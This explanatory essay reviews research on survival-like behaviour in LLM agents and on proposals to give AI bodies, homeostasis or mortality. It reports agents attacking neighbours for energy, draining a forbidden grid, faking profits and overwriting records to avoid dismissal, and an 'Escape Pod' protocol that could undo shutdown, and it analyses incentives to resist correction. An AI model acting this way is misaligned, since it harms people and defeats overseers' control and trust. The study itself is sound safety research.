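Lone agents found food competently. They collected two to three times as much energy when given the food's position as coordinates instead of on a map made of text characters, and GPT-4.1 gathered nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps. The researchers tested unlimited reproduction only with GPT-4o-mini, because growing populations made the runs expensive. Its agents reproduced without being told to, mostly soon after reaching the 150 units of energy required.

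With the population capped at 60, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. GPT-4.1-mini agents shared little and kept trying to reproduce. Once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, they settled beside the food, while GPT-4o agents went on exploring.

The researchers then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbor could roughly double that. In a separate test, they told an agent to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. The path was safe in some trials and led through poison in others. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model attacked, shared or carried out the task.

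| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared | Did the task, poison | Did the task, safe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 33 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
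| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 |

In the "game" condition, the researchers added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 percent. Every rate in the table is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, attacks fell from five to one, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

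The results of the two tests are too inconsistent to support Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that all eight models have something like a survival instinct. A stable preference for staying alive should have led a model both to attack its neighbor and to refuse to enter the poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbor in half of the trials but walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to enter the poison but usually gave its energy away.

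An agent might also refuse to enter the poison because it expects to die before reaching the treasure. The researchers warned that an agent stepping on the poison would "die soon", without saying how soon. If the treasure is five steps in, an agent that cares only about the treasure should stay out when the poison kills in three steps but go in when it kills in eight. The warning allows either reading, so a refusal doesn't show that the agent put its life before the task.

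### More energy than survival requires

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, began their agents' instructions by making survival for 13 rounds the "primary goal". Four copies of the same model each used 1 unit of power per turn and needed 12.5 units to last the whole run. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a city power grid for 10 units at a time. The instructions described tapping the grid as forbidden because it took power from hospitals and homes.

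The researchers ran 11 models ten times in each of three conditions. In the condition with the least energy, each of the four agents started with 10 units and the battery held another 10, so all could survive by taking 2.5 each. Gemini 2.0 Flash agents tapped the grid 36 times per run, out of 52 possible turns. Claude 3.5 Haiku agents almost never did, but they failed to share the battery well enough, and only 45 percent survived.

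In the richest condition, every agent started with 30 units, more than twice what it needed. Gemini 2.0 Flash agents still tapped the grid 24.7 times per run, and OpenAI o4-mini agents tapped it 26.6 times, compared with 34.2 in the poorest condition. Scarcity therefore made these models more harmful but accounts for less than a third of their taps. In one log, a Gemini agent with 16 units on turn 5 called its power "dangerously low", although it would use at most 9 in the remaining turns.

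The agents may have treated power as something to increase without limit. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested directly whether models stop when they have enough. At each step, a model received a reading of its internal state and chose how many potatoes to eat. Random disturbances also moved the reading. The model's score fell if the reading strayed too far from a set point in either direction, but the instructions never mentioned death. The researchers ran two models for ten trials of 100 steps.

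With one internal variable, both models mostly held it at its set point. With two independent variables, they often started well and then pushed one far past its target, even though their scores were falling. One model ate a larger amount at every step. Sometimes a model stopped correcting the other variable. Some trials went well to the end, but models seldom recovered once they started to overshoot.

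*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, suggests that models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions. After portions of 3, 4 and 5 potatoes, for example, the most likely next number in the text is 6, regardless of what the body needs. The paper also suggests that a confused model may fall back on maximizing a single quantity. Either hypothesis could also explain why agents hoard power, even if they have no wish to survive, though nobody has run both tests on the same models. The results are also a reason to doubt that bounded goals will make AI safer, because a model can understand a set point and still fail to keep to it.

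Mohammadi and Yavari also gave some agents two internal variables. "Cortisol" rose by 10 after each tap of the grid and fell by 1 per turn. While it was high, the agent read a statement that it felt guilty and had an impulse to put things right. "Endorphin" rose when the agent gave or received power or visited the discussion table, and while it was high, the agent read that it felt satisfied and connected to the group. In the poorest condition, the two together cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's taps from 36 to 8.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B's from 31.3 to 6.9. Cortisol alone cut them nearly as far, to 8.8 and 8.9. When similar statements were instead kept permanently in the instructions, Gemini's taps fell about as far, to 8.5, but Qwen's fell only to 20.8. Neither variable carried any reward, and cortisol reduced tapping because the agents acted as a guilty person might.

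### Agents that let themselves die

Newer models have run in simulated worlds for much longer. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* ran five towns of ten agents each, for up to about two weeks. The towns had the same rules, including bans on theft, violence and arson, and the agents had to earn energy to stay alive. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture.

All ten agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 were alive on day 16 and had committed no crimes. Agents in the Gemini 3 Flash town committed 683 crimes in 15 days. The Grok 4.1 Fast town collapsed after about four days and 183 crimes. In the GPT-5-mini town, the agents committed only two crimes, but they did not take the actions that would have earned them energy, and all died within a week. They may not have cared about surviving, or may have failed to find the right actions among more than 120 tools.

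One agent, Mira, helped end its own existence by casting the deciding vote for its removal after its relationships and the town's government had broken down. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". This single case doesn't show whether the agent weighed its survival against something else or was writing a fitting end for its character. Emergence AI reports that repeated runs went much the same way, but its figures come from one run of each town and it makes no claims about causes.

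Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, found that a change of goal could lead agents to give up their own survival. Five small models had to earn energy by answering exam questions, and every word they generated used some of it. The energy used by one call is

C = 0.015 · T · √S

where T is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens therefore use 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 for one of size 9. A correct answer earned 200 to 800 units, depending on its difficulty.

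All the agents had survival as their main motivation, but some also aimed to maximize their own energy and others the group's. Agents with the group goal gave energy to agents that had run out, and sometimes shut down as a result. Shutdown was not necessarily permanent, because a donation could revive an agent. An agent that expected its neighbors to revive it in turn would therefore have lost little by being generous.

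### Faking profits to avoid dismissal

A person can also threaten to remove an agent. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models manage a company's accounts and told them they would be dismissed after consecutive losses. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three. Across five runs per model, every report for the profitable years was accurate. For the final year, three models reported a false profit in 80 percent of runs and the fourth, Qwen3, in 40 percent. Models that faked a report often also overwrote the original data.

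In this comparison, the company's results and the agent's prospects get worse together. A model might fake a profit to please the board, or because its training text describes executives who did so. Giving the same loss-making accounts to a model whose job was safe would show how much the threat contributed.

Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models 1,000 written dilemmas, in which the model could accept a risk of being shut down or protect itself by doing harm. Each model gave one answer for users and another as "inner thoughts" that nobody else would see. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9 percent of its public answers and 92.7 percent of its private ones. Claude Opus 4.1 chose it privately in 2.9 percent of cases and refused to answer in 32 percent.

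Asking a model for its secret thoughts might reveal a hidden motive, but it might also prompt the model to invent one. One result suggests the model invents one. The version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason at length chose harm in 25.3 percent of its public answers but only 1.3 percent of its private ones. A model hiding a selfish plan would be expected to choose harm more often in private.

### Earning the money for computing

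Some agents on the real internet now have to pay for their own computing. Bankless, a cryptocurrency news outlet, describes Conway's Automaton, an open-source template for an agent designed to survive rather than to complete tasks. The software monitors the agent's wallet, cuts spending when the balance is low, and stops the agent when the balance runs out.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines a self-funding agent as one whose expected income covers its costs over a chosen period:

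E[R] ≥ C_inference + C_tools + C_cloud + C_transactions + C_retries

R is revenue, and the costs are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed attempts. Meeting this condition does not guarantee survival. Suppose an agent has $30, spends $15 a day, and has a 10 percent chance each day of a $150 sale. It breaks even on average, but it has an 81 percent chance of selling nothing in the first two days and running out of money.

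Deployed agents have so far earned almost nothing. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks, using models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The project began with a fixed balance of $600 and treated running out of money as death. No agent earned enough to keep going, so the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day. The first money any agent earned on its own came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent named sami.

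Some of the difficulty came from websites that demanded phone numbers and proof that the user was human. But Masumori and colleagues observed that a model able to solve an assigned problem was much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep it running. This finding is hard to reconcile with a strong, general drive to survive.

The agents' instructions make it harder to claim that they came to value survival on their own. The underlying software originally included an instruction not to pursue self-preservation. In late April the researchers deleted this instruction and described the agents as artificial life instead of assistants. The agents then began to do much more without prompting. The researchers were also changing other parts of the system, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new description from behavior that emerged by itself.

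*Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that a person who controls the computer can disable such an agent by shutting the machine down, however much money the agent has. The OpenLife agents devised an "Escape Pod" protocol for that situation, which may move an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere once the group agrees that its host machine has died. If the group could not tell a deliberate switch-off from a crash, the protocol could undo a person's decision to shut an agent down. The researchers say they can halt any agent and have seen no attempts to get around their controls.

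### Three explanations and how to separate them

Masumori and Ikegami attribute survival behavior to imitation. People write constantly about staying alive, and a model that learns to predict their text learns how they reason about it. The agents' messages often sound like fiction, such as "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world where agents know how much energy and time they have left, two agents stole energy from each other. One described its stealing as self-defense, and the other began a written record of the thefts.

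A second explanation is that survival helps with the task, as in Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals. A third is that training strengthens a disposition to keep going. For example, a model rewarded in training only for finished tasks could learn to avoid whatever interrupts them, and keep doing so in worlds where it has no task.

Changing the wording while keeping the rules the same can help separate these explanations. GPT-4o attacked less often when the researchers called the world a game, although it would still have died at zero energy. They interpret this as a sign of a genuine survival instinct that a game does not trigger. The result also fits the explanation that the model imitates survival stories, in which desperate people act differently from people playing a game. It fits less well with the explanation that the agent tries to survive in order to complete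 a task, because neither version gave it a task.

The opposite test changes what happens when an agent runs out of energy. In *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026), groups of six GPT or DeepSeek agents started with 38 units of energy each, used 3 a day plus 0.08 for every call to the model, and gained more by solving security puzzles. Agents averaged 23 calls a day, so one that solved no puzzles would last about eight days. The researchers deleted the instruction to survive for four of these groups, and for another four they kept the energy display but made running out harmless.

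Deleting the instruction about survival hardly changed how often agents rescued others that were about to run out of energy. When energy no longer had any effect, rescues fell from 12 to none and all energy transfers from 41 to 1, while agents kept competing for the puzzles. The agents therefore responded more to what energy did than to the instruction. But almost the entire drop came from two GPT worlds, because the DeepSeek agents had transferred very little energy before the change. Rescues also concern other agents' survival rather than the rescuer's own, and anyone playing a sensible character would stop giving away useless energy.

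There is less evidence about training. Lu and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside models that corresponds to self-preservation. Models in which this pattern was stronger misbehaved more under threat, and adjusting it changed their behavior. This suggests that the pattern is more general than a reaction to one prompt, but it does not show where the pattern came from, since a model could have acquired it from human text or from later training.

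Their results for Qwen3 come closer to a test, because two sizes of the model each have one version trained to reason at length and another trained to answer directly. In private answers, the larger reasoning version chose harm in 53.3 percent of cases and the larger direct version in 88.9 percent. For the smaller pair, the figures were 1.3 and 41.3 percent. Later training evidently matters a great deal, though here the reasoning versions chose to protect themselves less often. They also reasoned for longer before answering, which could explain some of the gap.

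Imitation, shaped by the goal and rules an agent is given, explains the data so far better than a single survival instinct does. One added sentence can change whether an agent attacks, and the same model can protect its life in one test and give it up in the next. The evidence that agents preserve themselves in order to complete a task remains weak, mainly because few experiments have tested this properly. A better version of the treasure test would state exactly when the poison kills, so that in some trials an agent could finish the task and then die. Running that test on one model at successive stages of its training would show whether training makes it less likely to enter the poisoned area.

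## Proposals to make AI safer by making it vulnerable

The experiments with language models don't show a single survival instinct, but some researchers think AI systems would be safer if people gave them one. Some of these researchers expect that a machine with a fragile body would care what happens to itself and, eventually, to people. Others are less interested in feelings and mainly want the moderation that comes with a set point.

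### A body that can fail

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, observe that engineers usually treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have its own "meta-goal" of self-preservation, as living things do. In their view, a mind registers the state of life in the body through feelings, which help regulate behavior. A machine with something like homeostasis might therefore gain a source of motivation and a way to judge its own actions, much as animals do through feelings.

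They propose building such machines from soft materials, with software that combines information from several senses. They expect the machines to have equivalents of feeling and to work better in a wider range of environments.

A robot can judge its actions by their effect on its body, as walking robots do when their reward includes motor temperature. Neither this nor the damage signals that roboticists call pain require the robot to feel anything. Even if a robot did feel damage to itself, it would not necessarily care about harm to others.

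Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, also start with an agent that tries to avoid death. They suggest that this could lead it to develop curiosity and an internal model of the world, but they report no experiments.

### From mortality to care

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, try to supply the missing step from self-preservation to concern for others. They call an agent mortal if it can enter a state from which it can't recover and in which its actions have no effect. Most simulated agents aren't mortal in this sense, because the program resets them after each death.

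A mortal agent will die unless it keeps working to stay alive. It can't foresee every danger, so its best protection is to keep many options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure these options by empowerment, the quantity that Ringstrom's Self-Preserving Agent tries to increase. Other agents can add to its options by cooperating or reduce them by competing. The researchers argue that, over a long enough future, an agent will often do best by keeping others able to act.

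They describe this kind of help as "instrumentally valuable", which means the help can stop when it is no longer useful. Suppose a robot can bring about 8 different outcomes alone, an empowerment of 3 bits. If it spends part of its time looking after the technician who repairs it, it can bring about 16, or 4 bits, so it does. Then it learns to repair itself and can bring about 32 outcomes alone, or 5 bits. If looking after the technician would still leave it with only 16, it stops. A more capable robot would need people less, so this kind of care would be weakest in the systems that safety researchers worry about most.

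Christov-Moore and colleagues also propose a route that depends less on exchange. An agent that is part of its environment has no fixed boundary between itself and everything else, so they suggest that it may come to treat other agents as part of itself if their behavior is coordinated with its own, reliable, or aligned with its future. But a person who is about to correct the agent or switch it off fits these conditions poorly. The agent might extend its concern to people who go along with it but not to those who object.

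They also expect that an agent that had learned the harm irreversible actions can do would avoid drastic gambles, including those that could make a powerful AI dangerous. Smashing a glass jar, for example, is much harder to undo than taking off its lid. But in their framework, death is the most irreversible event. If the agent regards being switched off as death, the same caution gives it a strong reason to prevent shutdown.

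Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that agents motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares people's priorities. They don't test either claim. As Omohundro argued, an agent without a built-in stake can still have a reason to survive, because surviving helps it achieve its other goals. Making it also value survival for its own sake gives it a second reason. The proposal is therefore worth its risk only if vulnerability reliably leads agents to care about others.

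### When simulated agents shared food

The closest experiments come from Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. They based their simplest simulation on studies of capuchin monkeys, which sometimes pass food through a mesh to a neighbor that has none. One agent, the Possessor, has food and chooses at each step whether to eat it or pass it. The other, the Partner, can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10 percent chance of becoming low at each step unless the agent is fed. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

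The Possessor's reward is the fall in its drive. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent:

| Version | Senses the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts in the reward | Learned to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes, at half weight | Yes, often when the Partner didn't need it |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes, at half weight | Yes, mostly when the Partner was low |

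Seeing that the Partner was starving made a difference only if the Partner's condition also affected the Possessor's reward. With this coupling, a Possessor whose own energy is high gains more on average by feeding a low-energy Partner than it loses by passing up the meal. Going from low to high energy reduces an agent's drive by 2.94, and the coupled Possessor immediately earns half of that, 1.47, for feeding the Partner. Without the coupling, it would earn nothing. Passing up the meal carries a 10 percent chance of losing 2.94, an average loss of 0.29.

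Only agents with the coupling learned to help in two larger worlds also. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares to a trapped Partner. In the other, both agents moved freely, but either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it.

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this research as direct support for their account of care. The experiments support the idea that coupled agents help each other, but the designers added the coupling. Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite agents that try to keep as many future paths open as possible. One of these agents gave up some of its own freedom so that a simulated pet could move more, but only when the designers counted the pet's states along with the agent's own. Neither result shows an agent extending its concern for itself to another.

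The experiments were also a poor test of whether mutual dependence alone can produce care. In the food-sharing world, the run ends for both agents if the Partner starves, so the Possessor must share to survive. But a Possessor that always eats keeps its energy high and earns a reward of zero at every step. It also earns zero once the run ends, so it loses nothing by letting the Partner starve. An alive bonus of 1 per step would give it a reason to share without any coupling. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, living indefinitely would be worth 100, while a run that ended after 20 steps would be worth about 18.

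In the world with accidents, each agent had one only about every 2,000 steps on average. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, help that far in the future has almost no value, so an agent had little reason to rescue its partner in the hope of being rescued later. Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument is about agents that look much further ahead, and nobody has yet run the experiment with a reward and a discount factor that would test it.

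### Reading somebody else's condition

The agents with cognitive or full empathy received their partner's exact internal state, which a real robot could not do. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man replaced that state with an outward expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed network calculated from each agent's energy. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then used the same method to estimate the Partner's energy from the Partner's expression.

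In the row of squares, pairs with full empathy and a trained decoder survived for 2,812 steps on average, compared with 1,182 when the decoder was untrained. When the Possessor could decode the Partner's energy but had no coupling, the pair lasted 342 steps, close to the 333 or so that an unfed Partner would last starting from its set point.

The method depends on the two agents expressing hunger in exactly the same way. A robot that learned from its own expressions could not use them to interpret a human face. It would have to learn what people's expressions mean from people, who can hide or exaggerate pain.

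Another difficulty with coupling is that the designer has to decide what happens to the person's term in the robot's drive if the person dies first. These experiments avoided the question by ending the run when either agent died. Suppose the person's drive is 2 and counts at half weight in the robot's drive. If the software removes that term when the person dies, the robot's drive falls by 1 and it receives a reward for the death. Keeping the term at its last value would remove that reward.

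The coupled reward also makes the robot's incentive to stay on depend on how it expects the patient's condition to change. A robot whose own condition is steady would lose reward by being switched off if it expects the patient to recover, and would gain reward if it expects the patient to decline. A care robot should probably be equally willing to be switched off in both cases.

### Goals that can be satisfied

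Roland Pihlakas, who also worked on the BioBlue tests of whether language models stop when they have enough, makes a case for homeostasis that doesn't depend on feelings or mortality. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, contrasts an agent that always wants more of something with one that has several targets and can overshoot any of them. A simple version gives the agent the score

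U = −[w₁(x₁ − x₁*)² + w₂(x₂ − x₂*)² + …]

where each x is the current value of something the agent looks after, x* is its set point, and w is its importance. The variables don't have to describe the agent's body. They could include the number of paperclips in a bin or a measure of how much the agent has disturbed its surroundings.

Like the drive in EVAAA, this formula squares the errors, so the agent prioritizes the variable furthest from its target. With equal weights, an error of 10 in one variable gives a penalty of 100, while errors of 5 in each of two variables give a total penalty of 50. When every variable is close to its target, the agent has little left to gain and can rest. Pihlakas argues that such an agent is less likely to take extreme action and has no strong incentive to prevent people from giving it new goals.

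Under this formula, the agent's score can't rise above zero but can fall without limit, so a target the agent can't reach may outweigh all the others. Pihlakas recognizes this problem and says the agent will have to abandon some goals, but leaves open how it should decide which.

A commenter on the post raised a different objection. Suppose an AI wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but finds every action slightly unpleasant. It wouldn't build a fortress to protect them from a tiny risk of theft. But it could copy its own program, delete the part that makes effort unpleasant, and leave the copy to build the fortress.

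With Pihlakas's formula and a weight of 1, losing all 100 paperclips would carry a penalty of 10,000. If the chance of theft is 1 in 10,000, removing that risk lowers the expected penalty by 1. The agent would not build the fortress if the effort carried a penalty of 5, but it would make the copy if that penalty were only 0.5. The set point limits how many paperclips the agent tries to have, but not how much work it will do or delegate to make sure it keeps them.

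Pihlakas accepts that this could happen but disputes the assumption that the copy would have no downside for the agent. The copy should have the original's other targets too, and the agent would be responsible for any damage the copy did. This helps only if the designer has included a target that the fortress would disturb. Pihlakas also replies that someone who orders 100 paperclips usually wants to take them away, so the agent doesn't need to guard them forever. That is a good answer for a task that can be finished, but not for a robot that has to keep its own battery charge or temperature near a set point for as long as it runs.

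Another commenter thought the approach well suited to agents with roughly human abilities that can't copy themselves in large numbers. Pihlakas presents homeostasis as necessary for a safe design but not sufficient.

### Changing the target

Whether Pihlakas's claim about interruption holds depends on how the agent scores a change that somebody else makes. Suppose it has 100 paperclips and a set point of 100, and a person wants to lower the set point to 50. If the agent judges the future by its present set point, a future with 50 paperclips has an error of 50 and a penalty of 2,500, so it has a reason to prevent the change. If it judges each moment by the set point at that time, it has little reason to prevent the change, but it might try to persuade people to choose set points that are easy to reach.

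Pihlakas wants the agent neither to resist changes to its targets nor to cause them, and says the details still need work. One suggestion is that the agent should expect its targets to change and therefore not plan far ahead. This would weaken its incentive to do either, but would also make it worse at long tasks.

A set point alone doesn't determine whether an agent would prefer to be switched off. That depends on how the agent is scored. If scoring stops at switch-off, an agent that can't reach its targets would prefer to be off, like any agent that expects only penalties. If the score still depends on what happens to the bin afterward, the agent has a reason to stay on whenever it expects the paperclips to disappear without it.

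### When a means becomes an end

For someone who wants parcels delivered or patients looked after, a robot's survival is a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a reward function that confuses means and ends even slightly can lead to very bad results.

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can move to a halfway state, where the reward is −1, and then to a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state. It can also stay in the halfway state.

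Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. To encourage progress, the designer changes the reward for the halfway state from −1 to 1. Staying there now earns 1 per step, while completing the cycle earns 101 in 102 steps, or about 0.99 per step. The agent therefore stays halfway forever and, by the original reward, gets −1 per step, the worst possible average.

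Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this example. They consider a reward that mixes each state's true reward with its *value*, which includes the rewards the state is expected to lead to. No matter how small the share of value in the mixture, the agent will stay halfway if the goal is worth enough and the common state takes long enough to leave. With the numbers above, a share of 3 percent is sufficient.

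The same thing happened in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A reward function learned from human judgments rewarded climbing, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

This kind of failure is likely when an agent can reach its real goal only rarely and can easily remain in a state that is useful but unrewarding in itself. A care robot could meet both conditions. It might help somebody recover only once in several months, but it could keep itself charged and undamaged every day. If the designer gave it even a modest reward at each step for being in good condition, it might earn the most reward by staying at its dock.

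Rewarding a means to an end does not always cause this problem. Singh and colleagues' agents did better with a penalty for thirst because it helped them learn to drink within their short lives. Keramati and Gutkin's reward function also offers some protection because it rewards a fall in drive rather than each meal. In Yoshida and Man's coupled version, a helper that let its partner go hungry so that it could feed it later would lose as much reward as it gained without discounting, and more than it gained with discounting.

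Marklund and colleagues also describe a thought experiment in which a reward meant to teach an agent to shut down could accidentally encourage it to stay on. The designer wants the agent to shut down when it finishes, and the reward function gives it some credit for steps toward shutting down. The agent can earn no more credit once it is off, so it might keep preparing to shut down and never do it.

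### No stake in carrying on

Other people want AI to have no interest in its own survival. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. He suggests it could also check other AI systems' actions and block those it judged too likely to cause harm.

Such a system would have neither an instrumental nor a terminal reason to survive, provided its training scored each answer separately. If training instead rewarded it for accurate predictions over a long future, it could have a reason to keep running and make the world easier to predict, like the prediction-seeking agent that Ring and Orseau described. The system also couldn't directly replace a robot that has to lift a patient or search a collapsed building, the kinds of work that Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind.

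In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that forbids its models from ever resisting correction or shutdown, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The models must also count any violation of the code as a failure, even if they complete the task. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 on, Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

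Whether this rule would remove the incentive to resist shutdown depends on how training scores a failure. Suppose an agent earns 10 for finishing a task and 0 if it is shut down first. If resisting also earns 0 when detected, but one time in ten goes undetected and lets the agent finish, then resisting earns 1 on average and accepting shutdown earns 0. A penalty of more than about 1.1 for being caught would make accepting shutdown the better choice. The penalty has to make resistance score lower on average than an unfinished task, so it must grow if violations become harder to detect.

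This approach requires the model only to accept being shut down, not to share people's vulnerability or care about them. It also has fewer ways to fail than a design that gives the model a reason to survive and then relies on care to restrain it. But a model that lets anyone with access shut it down is only as safe as the people who control it. Christov-Moore and colleagues also want agents whose concern for others would persist in unfamiliar situations, which a rule about shutdown doesn't provide.

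### Machines that could suffer

If Man and Damasio are right, their machines raise the same moral problem as Asada's empathetic robot, which its designers would have to hurt to train. Agents in homeostatic experiments often starve thousands of times before they learn to eat. If later agents could feel hunger, training them this way would cause suffering on a large scale, and they could not have agreed to it.

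Switching such a machine off might also harm it. Its owners would then have a moral reason to hesitate when safety might require them to switch it off quickly.

According to Reuters, Microsoft's draft declares that the company's AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. Anthropic says in its constitution for its model Claude that it is deeply uncertain whether Claude could have sentience or moral status. A company's declaration can't settle whether a machine feels anything, and an answer for today's models might not hold for a machine designed to feel.

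The experiments on sharing food suggest that designers may not need to take this risk. The Possessor in the simplest experiment had a network with only 16 hidden units, and few people would suppose it felt hunger or sympathy. It learned to help because its reward included the Partner's condition, and a robot's reward could include a person's condition in the same way.
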